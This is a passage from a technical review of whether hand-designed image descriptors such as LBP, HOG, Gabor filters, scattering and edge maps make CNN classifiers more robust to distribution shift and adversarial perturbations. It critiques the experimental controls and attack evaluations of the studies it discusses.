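| Even, lighting | SIFT | 87.1% | 94.8% |
| Uneven, lighting | SIFT | 72.4% | 84.8% |
| Even, rotation | Colour LBP | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Uneven, rotation | Colour histogram | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Even, scale | Colour histogram | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Uneven, scale | Colour histogram | 73.3% | 70.4% |
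| Even, several changes | Colour LBP | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Uneven, several changes | SIFT | 31.6% | 60.8% |

The comparison overstates how well the hand-designed features do, because the table lists the best of 35 descriptors for each row. Someone who has to choose one descriptor in advance would do worse. The best all-round choice, a colour LBP, averaged 73.8% over the ten conditions, against 83.9% for ResNet-50.

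Hand-designed descriptors did best where the classes were nearly identical and nothing else varied. On grades of wood flooring, a colour LBP descriptor scored 75.1%, against 53.0% for ResNet-50 and 69.0% for the best of the leading networks. But even under steady conditions with uniform textures, networks did significantly better on eight of the 14 collections, and hand-designed descriptors on only four.

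Several of these collections move the lamp as well as dimming it, which may explain the lighting results for LBP. LBP codes stay the same under any increasing change of gray levels, but a lamp at a new angle puts the other side of each grain in shadow. That reverses which pixels are brighter, which no increasing change can do. Colour LBPs also did worse than gray-level descriptors under new lighting, a failure like the one that gray-world normalisation fixed in FLEX-LBP.

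The design of Bello-Cerezo and colleagues' study limits what it can show about robustness. In the tests with changing conditions, the training set was a random eighth of the pictures, so it would often include several lamps or angles. These tests therefore measure tolerance of mixed conditions more than transfer to a new one. The networks had also been pretrained on huge collections of photographs, while the hand-designed descriptors were computed from fixed formulas. The study did not combine the two kinds of feature, so its results can't show what a hybrid would gain.

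*Integrating shape- and CNN-based features for zero-shot and low-shot learning* (Basu, Dey and colleagues, 2024) compared CNN features alone with the same features combined with a "shape context", which records, for each point on an object's outline, the directions and distances of the other points. The task was to tell five military vehicles apart in pictures with simulated camouflage, distortion, discolouration or partial cover. Adding the shape context helped ResNet-50 under every kind of damage, helped Inception-V3 under only one, and did not help VGG-16.

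The same descriptor can look valuable or useless depending on the network that uses it. It also depends on another network to cut out the vehicle before the program can trace an outline. The image damage was synthetic, so this experiment is closer to the corruption benchmarks than to a change of camera.

### Other hospitals and other scanners

Hand-designed features are widely studied in medicine, where the field is called radiomics. A program measures the shape, brightness and texture of a region in a scan, such as a tumour, and a classifier uses these measurements to predict a diagnosis or the course of the disease. Many of the texture measures are based on co-occurrence. Researchers increasingly combine radiomic features with features from deep networks.

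The descriptors vary with the scanner. Noise alone raises co-occurrence contrast, so a noisier scanner gives a higher value for the same tissue than a cleaner one. A classifier with a threshold between those two values would give the tissue a different label depending on the scanner.

*Consensus in the Parliament of AI* (2025), which covers lung-cancer scans from several centres, reports that deep features, like hand-designed ones, are biased by differences in scanner hardware, image reconstruction and protocol. It calls for harmonisation, which means adjusting the features so that sites become comparable. ComBat, a common method, estimates how much each feature's average and spread differ between sites and removes the difference. This requires scans from the new site. If one hospital treats sicker patients, careless use can remove real differences between patients along with those caused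 by the scanner.

Results from within a single dataset tend to favour combining hand-designed and learned features. *Integrating Radiomics with Deep Learning Enhances Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Delineation* (2025) trained the same network on brain scans with and without radiomic features, which is the right control. Average overlap with the true lesions, precision and sensitivity all rose in cross-validation, in which each part of the dataset takes a turn as the test set. This doesn't show whether the gain would hold at a hospital that contributed no training scans.

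Results on external data are scarcer. *The added value for MRI radiomics and deep-learning for glioblastoma prognostication* (2025) sets out a suitable design for brain tumours, with three datasets for training and internal testing and three others used only for external testing. However, it compares radiomic models with deep ones, so it doesn't measure how much a network gains from radiomic features at an unfamiliar site.

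The review *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026) finds that too few studies in the field use external validation, and says that performance frequently declines on independent data. It also warns that researchers often select features using the full dataset before splitting it, which inflates internal results because the test patients have already influenced the model. Fusion may be especially prone to this error because it adds hundreds of features to select from.

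None of these studies uses a deep-only control to measure how much hand-designed features add at another hospital. The internal gains are plausible, particularly since medical datasets are small and fixed features help most when data is scarce. It is not known whether the features make a network more robust to a new scanner, and there is reason to expect that they sometimes make it less robust, because the features themselves depend on the scanner.

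### Using texture to find what to discard

Every front end so far gives the classifier features that might be useful. In *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) instead used a texture descriptor to find information that the classifier should not use, and removed it during training.

Co-occurrence counts were chosen because they capture a picture's source and little of its content. On a mixture of four collections of digits, a classifier using the counts identified the collection 95.2% of the time and the digit only 16.4%. For SURF, a descriptor of local gradient patterns, the figures were 80.9% and 56.3%, so removing the information it captures would also have removed much of the information about the digit.

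Their system has an ordinary network and a small texture branch, which computes a trainable version of the counts. For a batch of pictures, let $F_A$ hold the class scores from both parts together and $F_G$ the scores from texture alone, with one row per picture. Training then uses

$$F_L=\big(I-F_G(F_G^{\top}F_G)^{-1}F_G^{\top}\big)F_A.$$

This is the residual of a linear regression, the part of $F_A$ that $F_G$ cannot predict. If four pictures have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 for some class, and texture scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the best multiple of the texture scores is 2, which predicts 2, 2, −2 and −2. Subtracting this prediction leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the network has to predict the label from differences that texture doesn't explain. At test time, the ordinary network runs without the texture branch.

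Wang and colleagues tested this on PACS, which shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth:

| Style left out of training | AlexNet | AlexNet with texture projected out |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Cartoon | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Photo | 87.7% | 87.9% |
| Sketch | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Average | 67.0% | 70.2% |

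A rival method with three AlexNets, one for each training style, averaged 70.3%. Unlike the projection, it needs a style label for each training picture.

Some of the 3.2-point gain may come from extra training rather than from removing texture. Wang and colleagues had trouble training the full system on PACS, so they first fine-tuned an AlexNet, then froze its lower layers and trained the top classifier for another 100 passes with the projection. The AlexNet in the table had only ordinary fine-tuning. A fairer control would have had the same 100 extra passes without the projection.

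Discarding texture also lowers accuracy when the texture carries useful information. In a simpler test using SURF features of office objects from three sources, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 14.7% on the source with unfamiliar backgrounds, but fell from 40.5% to 34.3% and from 40.0% to 37.8% on the other two. Those two have similar backgrounds, so a classifier that used the background had an advantage when one was in the training data and the other was the test. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a slight loss of accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits, because the texture branch picks up some of the digit's shape.

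The gains vary by style, as they did for EVNets, which helped with software-made drawings but not with sketches by people. "Style" covers several kinds of change, and a front end or projection helps with those that affect the information it discards.

### Detecting AI-generated images

To tell a photograph from a generated image, a detector has to use the faint noise in the picture and ignore the object it shows. Detectors therefore often begin with fixed high-pass filters, which remove the smooth content, or with a noise residual, which is the picture minus a smoothed copy of itself. The most important change they face is the arrival of new generators, because companies release them faster than anyone can collect training images.

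Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues ran a well-controlled test in *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening* (2026). They trained the same CNN on original pictures, residuals, or "whitened" residuals, each time with 600 real photographs and 600 images from one generator. They then tested it on generators absent from training and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

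Whitening removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which differs from one generator to the next. For each picture, the program collects all small patches of the residual, computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and uses the central column of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ as a filter. Because the filter is computed from the picture itself, scaling the residual up or down does not change the filtered result. The reasoning resembles that of Wang and colleagues, who also use a formula to remove a simple statistic because it identifies the source better than the class.

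Compared with using the original pictures, plain residuals raised average accuracy on unseen generators by 3.7 points, but made some detectors worse. Whitened residuals raised it by 12.6 points. The detector trained on DALL-E 2 images gained 31.8 points. Whitening did not work well for Adobe Firefly and Glide, whose residuals still looked different from those of the other generators.

The real photographs used for training and testing all came from one collection. The detector may have partly learned to recognise that collection, so its accuracy could drop on photographs from a new camera even if it doesn't drop on images from a new generator.

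Detectors that use learned features can also do better than those that use fixed filters. *CoDA* (2026) reports that PatchCraft, a detector that relies on high-pass filtering, scored 100% on images from ProGAN, an early generator, but 70.0% on CycleGAN and 58.6% on a set of deepfakes. It averaged 84.8% over eight sets. UFD, which puts a simple classifier on the frozen features of a large pretrained model, averaged 89.1% and scored at least 80% on every set.

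### After recompression

Pilavcı and colleagues did not test recompressed images, although most pictures online have gone through JPEG compression at least once. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are largest for fine detail. At quality 50, the standard table has steps of up to 121, and any wave weaker than half its step is rounded to zero. The faint patterns that high-pass filters detect are among the first details lost.

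Recent tests support this. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark with images from current generators, reports that JPEG compression suppresses the traces that detectors commonly use, and that blur substantially affects detectors that rely on fine detail. FPD, one of the steadier detectors, still scored 73.8% at JPEG quality 50 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 81.7% on images from FLUX.2. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) found a residual-based detector reasonably robust overall, but at qualities of 50 and 30 its accuracy fell more for Midjourney than for StarGAN, an older generator. Enlarging the images also reduced accuracy, probably because interpolation smooths the residual.

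Relying on larger structures instead also has limits. *FAIR* (2026) describes a training method that makes a detector depend less on local texture. The method improved accuracy at mild and moderate compression, but at heavy compression the edges of the 8 by 8 blocks formed a false structure that caused detection errors.

Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes a model that had learned to classify images by their JPEG artefacts alone. This can happen when the real training pictures are JPEG files and the generated ones are not. A high-pass front end makes this shortcut easier to learn, because it removes the content and leaves the artefacts.

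*RealHD* (2026) tests a front end that measures the local entropy, or disorder, of an image's noise. Networks trained on this input beat the same networks trained on original images or on plain noise, which served as controls. The paper also includes a compression test, but the advantage over the controls was measured on RealHD's own images, so it doesn't show how well the front end works on recompressed images from a new generator.

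Augmentation again accounts for part of the robustness. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) uses 30 fixed high-pass filters, and its detector improved as the filters became more varied. It also examined NPR, a detector based on differences between neighbouring pixels, which was very accurate on clean images but extremely fragile under JPEG compression and blur when trained without augmentation. Adding compressed, blurred and shrunken pictures to the 30-filter detector's training data improved its results both on processed images and on clean images from unseen generators.

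## Do they resist adversarial perturbations?

A front end of hand-designed features might remove an adversarial perturbation before it reaches the network, because the perturbation is small by definition and these features discard many small changes. If a perturbation reverses none of the comparisons behind an LBP histogram, the histogram stays the same, and so does the predicted label. HOG's bins and Canny's thresholds can also discard small changes, and smoothing averages out changes of opposite sign.

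An attacker chooses pixel errors that don't cancel. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is a change of eight gray levels out of 255 per pixel. Random changes of eight levels, up or down, give a Sobel response with a standard deviation of about 28, and smoothing over 3×3 patches first reduces that to about 11. But an attacker who brightens the dark side of an edge by eight levels and darkens the bright side by eight erases a step of 16 levels, with or without smoothing. In a Canny map, raising a faint contour above the high threshold at a single point can switch on the whole connected stretch. An LBP bit can flip wherever two pixels differ by less than 16 levels, and in the noise test for FLEX-LBP, neighbouring pixels differed by only 4.3 levels on average.

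### How a weak attack can look like a strong defence

Most attacks calculate the gradient, which is how much a slight change to each pixel would alter the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Both fail if the gradient is zero or wrong. Canny maps and LBP codes have zero gradient almost everywhere, and a front end that adds random noise gives a different gradient each time. In either case, the attack may miss harmful perturbations that exist.

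Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on unusable slopes. They broke six completely and one partly. To attack a random stage, they averaged the slopes over many random draws. To attack a stage without useful slopes, they ran the real stage forwards and used a smooth approximation only to compute the slopes. FLEX-LBP's straight-through estimator does the same thing during training, so attackers can use this method against any front end that can be trained with it.

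They also list signs that an attack has failed: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the model beat attacks with full access, or a larger budget doesn't lower accuracy. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defense is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case.

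Attacks that approximate a defence's gradients can still overestimate its robustness. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt a defence that applies a random series of image operations before the network. Its accuracy under attack was 52.3% when small networks trained to imitate the operations supplied most of the gradients, 36.5% when the attack computed gradients as if the operations did nothing, and 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed.

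### HOG under attacks built for a CNN

Hsain and colleagues avoided the problem of slopes by computing perturbations on a different classifier, VGG16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and passing the altered pictures to classifiers that use HOG features. This is a transfer attack, which requires no knowledge of the target classifier. They tested four classical classifiers and a small neural network on seven versions of HOG with perturbations of up to four gray levels, and on one of those versions again with up to eight. At four levels, the classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy under FGSM. At eight, the largest loss was 82.3%.

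However, they scored the classifiers on the same images they had trained them on. Their reason was that they wanted to measure relative drops, not accuracy on new images. But memorising the training images also affects the drop, as the results for the basic version of HOG show:

| Classifier on HOG | Clean, cross-validated | Clean, training images | Training images after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
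| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |

The kernel SVM, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, did almost as well under attack as it had on unaltered pictures in cross-validation. Nearest neighbours did slightly better. Much of their apparent loss may therefore come from no longer benefiting from memorised training pictures. An unaltered training picture is its own nearest neighbour, and any change to it, adversarial or not, breaks that perfect match. The linear SVM memorised very little, so its fall in accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4% is the best evidence that the perturbation survives HOG feature extraction.

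FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 40 combinations of classifier and setting. The gradients came from VGG16, so this result isn't a sign of bad gradients here. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD fits its perturbation too closely to VGG16, and that HOG then removes the parts specific to that network. Alternatively, FGSM may do more damage because it changes every pixel by the full budget and so adds more plain noise, to which HOG is sensitive. A control with random noise of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

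AlexNet lost 14.4% of its accuracy to FGSM in the same study, less than any of the HOG classifiers. This isn't enough to rank the methods or conclude that HOG is more fragile than a CNN, because all the perturbations came from one network, Hsain and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, and memorisation inflates some losses more than others. The results do show that HOG does not make a classifier immune. They provide little evidence about an attacker who knows that the target uses HOG and can attack the histogram directly.

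### Edge maps and adversarial training

Edge maps did better than raw pixels under PGD in Borji's experiments, but that result shows one of the warning signs. The network that used redrawn edge maps scored 25.9% with an attack budget of eight gray levels and 25.3% with 32, although an attack aimed at the edges should become much stronger when its budget quadruples.

Borji's main proposal, Shape Defense, combines edge maps with adversarial training, which computes new perturbations against the network throughout training and teaches it to label the results correctly. The network receives the colour channels and an edge map, and the program redraws the map from the pixels before classifying. Borji also added the edge map to two established, cheaper recipes, fast and free adversarial training. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of eight levels:

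| Training recipe | Pixels, clean | Pixels, attacked | With edges, clean | With edges, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borji's own | 80.7% | 45.0% | 83.4% | 66.1% |
| Fast | 76.7% | 38.1% | 86.6% | 41.6% |
| Free | 77.4% | 44.9% | 77.7% | 45.2% |

The 21-point gain in the top row shrinks to 3.5 and 0.3 points with the established recipes. The top row also has a separate problem. The attack treated the edge map as another input channel and altered it along with the pixels, but Borji's program then discarded the altered map and drew a new one. Accuracy was 15.5% before the redrawing and 66.1% after it, so much of the attack evidently consisted of changes that never reached the classifier. A real attacker can change only the pixels and would have concentrated on those.

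Borji tried two attacks designed with the edge detector in mind. One replaced the Canny detector with a learned edge detector called HED, and the other replaced it with a network trained to copy Canny's output. The attacks succeeded against these stand-in systems, but the resulting images mostly failed to fool the classifier with the real Canny detector, which Borji attributes to Canny's black-and-white output. The test is weak, however, because the stand-ins replaced Canny in both the forward pass and the gradient calculation. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a stage in both was either useless or many times less effective than keeping the real stage in the forward pass.

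An attacker can mislead at least one kind of edge detector. In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) attacked HED directly. Changing each pixel by at most 16 gray levels lowered its F-score, which combines missed and false edges, from 0.775 to 0.312. The attack could remove faint boundaries, add false ones and make the detector output a pattern the attacker chose.

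The perturbations also fooled classifiers that had no separate edge stage. Perturbations designed to create edges everywhere reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 35.0%. When the pixels of a similar perturbation were shuffled, accuracy was 71.4%, so the effect depended on the perturbation's structure as well as its size. Perturbations computed against a ResNet-18 classifier, however, did not change HED's F-score. This fits Borji's observation that ordinary attacks leave edge maps nearly intact, and explains why such attacks are a poor test of an edge-based defence.

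Canny's detector may be harder to fool than HED, which is a CNN. Cosgrove and Yuille found that strong, local edges usually survived the attack, which worked best on boundaries that need wider context, such as a mountain against the sky. Canny's detector doesn't use that context. But a classifier needs some of those faint boundaries, and an attacker can also exploit the thresholds in Canny's method.

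### Gabor layers that training can adjust

Gabor filters have useful gradients, so they are easier to test with attacks such as PGD. Pérez and colleagues replaced up to three early layers of several CNNs with Gabor filters and let training adjust the filters' stripe width, window and phase. For a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.6% to 30.1% at a perturbation budget of eight intensity levels, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.7 points. For a Wide ResNet on photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 49.4% at a budget of two levels but stayed at 1.0% at eight.

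The 23.6% accuracy for an ordinary VGG16 is suspiciously high. Borji's raw-pixel network kept 1.8% at the same budget, and ordinary CNNs usually fall to about zero. Pérez and colleagues ran a careful attack, with 200 steps and ten random starting points, but their ordinary AlexNet scored 4.8% on CIFAR-100 at eight levels and 5.4% at 16, so the attack at 16 levels missed perturbations that the attack at eight had found. Some of the Gabor layers' advantage could come from making perturbations harder for the attack to find.

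Pérez and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the gain. A filter's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change when its input changes. They derive an upper bound on this constant for Gabor filters and add a training term that lowers the bound by narrowing the Gabor window. At the extreme, the filter copies the image, so the perturbation passes through unchanged.

The scattering transform is guaranteed not to move pictures further apart, but this has the same limit. Dividing every pixel by 100 also satisfies the guarantee, and the next layer can undo the division by multiplying by 100. Robustness depends on the size of the perturbation relative to the differences between classes. If scattering shrinks both, the classifier can still amplify what remains.

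### Wavelets with noise against VOneNet

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested both kinds of fixed front end at the standard budget of eight levels, 16 times the strength at which the VOneNet front end had looked comparable to adversarial training. They replaced the first layer of a three-layer CNN with VOneNet's Gabor bank or a scattering transform, and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. They then attacked the networks with PGD, using 20 steps and averaging the gradients over ten random draws at each step. They also ran the version of AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks, that is designed for randomized models.

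| First stage | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 Gabor bank, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 Gabor bank with its noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Random fixed filters with the same kind of noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Scattering, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scattering with noise of 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering with noise of 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
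| Learned layer, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Scattering alone gave the best clean accuracy but no protection against adversarial perturbations. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raised accuracy under PGD to 24.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 30 points. The fairest comparison is between models with similar clean accuracy. Three of them score between 56% and 59% on clean images, and their accuracy under PGD is 9.5% for the V1 bank with noise, 20.7% for scattering with noise and 31.5% for adversarial training.

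A three-layer CNN is also a weak baseline. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for a larger, adversarially trained network at about the same perturbation budget. Su and Kempe's results don't show whether scattering with noise would gain as much from a larger back end.

### Why the stronger suite leaves more accuracy

The ranking reverses in the last column of the table, where scattering with noise appears to beat adversarial training by more than 13 points under AutoAttack. But every model with noise is more accurate under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD, so it should reduce accuracy further, as it does for the adversarially trained network.

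The likely reason is that a randomized classifier sometimes makes a mistake by chance. Suppose it mislabels a slightly altered picture on one draw in five. An attack that stops at the first mistake may settle on that picture, which the classifier will label correctly four times out of five when tested again. PGD with averaged slopes keeps going and may reach a picture that the classifier mislabels nine times out of ten. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, handled this by choosing for each picture the attack that did better on average over five runs.

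The same reversal appears elsewhere. With Sitawarin and colleagues' random image operations, a classifier labelled 61.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under AutoAttack, 33.8% under a simpler attack with averaged slopes, and 29.9% under their own improved attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also questions AutoAttack's reliability for defences that clean up a picture with a random generative process. The PGD column is therefore the better guide for the random models in the table, though its figures are still upper limits on their true robustness.

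These figures may be too high, because ten draws per step is not many. For *DRIFT* (2025), a defence built on random filters, increasing the draws from five to 20 lowered accuracy by about 19 points at budgets of four to eight levels. At eight levels, more than six of those points were lost between ten and 20 draws.

### Re-tests from 2024 to 2026

The most thorough recent re-test concerns a related defence, partly inspired by biological vision, that gives a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. They then computed perturbations on a copy of the model without the step that hid its gradients, averaged over up to 100 random draws and changed the loss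 function. Accuracy fell to 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

The first version of that re-test had a bug that allowed perturbations far above the budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reported the bug and argued that the defence kept some real robustness. The 11% comes from the corrected version. To catch such errors in attacks, Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the perturbed images and measuring the perturbations with a separate program.

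Newer papers still report results with the warning signs. Two of the three noisy retina models in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* were more accurate under PGD than under the one-step FGSM (83.1% against 75.7%, and 85.0% against 79.4%). Unless the PGD budget was smaller, either the iterative attack got stuck or the perturbations were made on another network. In either case, the results would not show how the models cope with an attacker who knows the front end. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% accuracy for a random network without hand-designed filters, under AutoAttack's version for random models. Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced accuracy below that, although that attack had no access to the random network.

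Some defences withstand careful attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) compared systems that compress and rebuild a picture before classifying it. One looked robust only because its gradients were useless to attackers, but those that rebuilt realistic detail lost little accuracy even when the attacks worked around that problem. However, these were learned compressors, and their success doesn't carry over to Gabor filters or wavelets.

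### What is left for the filters

Noise gives some real protection. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that noise makes a network's responses to clean and adversarial pictures overlap, so later layers treat the two more alike. Too much noise also makes different classes overlap, which is consistent with the 30 points of clean accuracy that scattering lost.

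In Su and Kempe's experiments, neither fixed filters without noise nor noise after random filters helped usefully at the standard budget. Scattering and noise together did much better, so the choice of filters seems to affect how well noise works. But the comparison between filters is uneven, because the V1 bank produces 524,288 outputs per picture and scattering only 15,552, so a network behind the V1 bank can average away far more of the noise. Gaussian noise of 0.35 lowered clean accuracy by one point with the V1 bank and by 40 points with scattering. Scattering may have looked more robust only because the same noise obscured more of its signal.

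A proper test would match random filters to the scattering transform in number of outputs and signal-to-noise ratio, then attack both using 100 noise draws per step. Until someone runs this test, there is no good estimate of how much robustness the wavelets add beyond what the noise provides.

The estimates are better for front ends combined with adversarial training, and the added benefit is small. Gabor layers, with the extra term that narrows their windows, raised accuracy under attack by 2.1 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.1 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100. Edge maps added 0.3 and 3.5 points with the two established recipes, but the attack used to measure those gains was not computed through the edge detector. The most promising result may be the gain on clean pictures, where the edge map raised accuracy from 76.7% to 86.6% with fast adversarial training. Adversarial training usually lowers clean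 accuracy, so a front end that recovers some of it would be useful even if it stopped no more attacks. With free adversarial training, however, clean accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, so the benefit depends on the recipe.

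## Do the gains survive fair controls and stronger baselines?

To credit a descriptor with making a network robust, an experiment has to change the descriptor and keep everything else the same. Most comparisons set a hybrid beside an ordinary network that also differs in depth, number of parameters or tuning. A cleaner experiment would train the same back end behind five different first stages:

1. the hand-designed descriptor
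2. fixed random filters, as many as the descriptor has and with outputs of the same strength
3. a plain blur that removes about as much fine detail
4. a trainable layer of the same size
5. no special stage, with the spare parameters added to the back end

If the random filters do as well as the descriptor, the benefit comes from freezing the first stage, not its design. If the blur does as well, the benefit comes from losing detail. Each network needs the same augmentation and the same tuning effort. Each also needs several runs from different random starting points, because a difference of one or two percentage points can be chance. The final test should use a distribution shift that nobody looked at while designing the descriptor.

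Researchers have run parts of this design. Minskiy and Bober removed the scattering features and kept the layers that connected them to the network. Lengyel and colleagues tried simpler edge maps in the same position, and Barbulescu and colleagues replaced Gabor filters based on monkey data with filters whose parameters were drawn uniformly. Patel and colleagues did not include the shortened network without its edge branch. Piper and colleagues trained their main networks three times each and removed parts of the front end one by one, but they did not include random filters or a blur in their main comparisons.

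### Can random filters do the same job?

Random filters are a surprisingly strong control. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues found that random filters followed by rectification, pooling and local normalisation worked almost as well as learned ones. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) points out that the 2009 study used small networks and a small dataset, which made random filters look better. In its own larger experiments, even features transferred from a distant task beat random ones.

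Random filters fall further behind learned ones when they fill more layers. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) compares the best random and learned versions of small CNNs on CIFAR-10. With one layer of filters, the random version scored 66.5% and the learned one 68.1%. With three layers, the scores were 74.8% and 89.3%. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) reports that as VGG networks get deeper, freezing only the first layer makes almost no difference to their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

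Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, explain why later layers can make up for random filters. Many networks follow a convolution with a "pointwise" layer, which adds up the channels at each pixel with learned weights. Adding up the outputs of several filters gives the same result as applying one filter that is the weighted sum of them. Take two arbitrary filters that each cover two pixels, with weights (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then

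$$0.8\,(1,2)-0.6\,(3,1)=(-1,1),$$

which is a simple edge detector. With enough random filters, a pointwise layer can build any filter of the same size, as long as nothing nonlinear comes in between.

One study froze every spatial filter in several networks at its random starting value and trained the rest. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50, which has pointwise layers after its spatial filters, lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, while networks without this arrangement lost at least 16. The study then gave a small ResNet 128 times as many random filters, with a pointwise layer after each set. This network scored 91.89%, against 91.60% for the standard version with learned filters.

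The frozen networks also became more robust to a one-step attack of one gray level, and eventually beat the fully trained ones. Gavrikov and Keuper think that freezing limits overfitting. They call the gain mostly academic and doubt that it would hold under a strong attack. But VOneNet and EVNet made most of their gains under attack against perturbations about this weak, so some benefit at that strength is possible without designed filters.

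Matching an ordinary network on clean images is easy for a front end that replaces one layer, since random filters often do it too. The scattering transform replaces several layers, so its near-tie with ResNet-18 on ImageNet is more impressive.

### Random filters against Gabor filters

Su and Kempe ran the random-filter control on VOneNet, with four kinds of noise after the filters. Each result below gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and then under PGD at a budget of eight gray levels:

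| Noise after the filters | V1 Gabor bank | Random filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4%, 0.9% | 68.7%, 2.4% |
| Constant, standard deviation 0.35 | 63.0%, 0.0% | 64.5%, 0.0% |
| Variance equal to the output | 63.4%, 0.7% | 69.7%, 0.0% |
| VOneNet's own noise | 58.7%, 9.5% | 68.3%, 0.1% |

The Gabor bank has a clear advantage only in the last row, which uses VOneNet's noise. This noise is stronger than the noise in the row above because the outputs are scaled to match spike counts. For an output of 1, its standard deviation is about 1.85 instead of 1. It lowered the Gabor network's clean accuracy by almost six points but the random network's by less than half a point, so it probably obscured much less of the random filters' signal. A fair comparison would rescale the random filters until the noise lowered both networks' clean accuracy by the same amount.

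Su and Kempe tested only adversarial perturbations. For common corruptions, the closest comparison is by Barbulescu and colleagues, who found that monkey-based Gabor filters beat uniformly drawn ones by about two points. This suggests that the choice of filters can matter, but both sets were Gabor filters, so the comparison doesn't include random weights.

*Making neural networks more neural* (Freeman, 2026) describes an experiment by Kang, Baek and Paik on changes of style. They replaced the first layer of an AlexNet with fixed Gabor filters, trained the network on one style from PACS and tested it on the others. It transferred better than the ordinary network, for example from photographs to sketches. Other filters in the same position did worse, as did trainable Gabor filters. These comparisons are close to the right controls, and they favour the hand-designed features. The Gabor layer's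 outputs also varied along fewer dimensions, about six instead of nine, which Kang and colleagues connect with less overfitting.

AlexNet is a weak baseline, however, and PACS has only thousands of pictures per style, so the experiment tests fixed filters where they should do best. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, also report that networks with fixed Gabor banks were about 20 to 35% more accurate than ordinary networks on unfamiliar kinds of picture. They made those test sets themselves, and an independent set would be a harder test.

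### A plain blur

The blur control raises the most doubt about the benefit of edge-based hybrids. The thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images blurred with a low-pass filter. Accuracy on the 15 common corruptions rose from 72.5% to 79.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.4% to 91.1%. The 7.3-point gain on corrupted images is larger than the 5.8 points that ODF-Net, with its 16 edge filters and parallel branch, gained over the same kind of network.

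The two methods also help and hurt on mostly the same corruptions. The table gives the change in percentage points relative to each study's own ordinary ResNet-18. The last column gives results from the low-pass filter experiment for AugMix, an augmentation method that trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each picture.

| Test pictures | ODF-Net | Low-pass filter | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
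| Clean | +0.1 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| All 15 corruptions | +5.8 | +7.3 | +10.3 |
| Glass blur | +17.4 | +34.3 | +13.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +10.6 | +11.5 | +23.5 |
| Pixelation | +9.5 | +16.2 | +5.6 |
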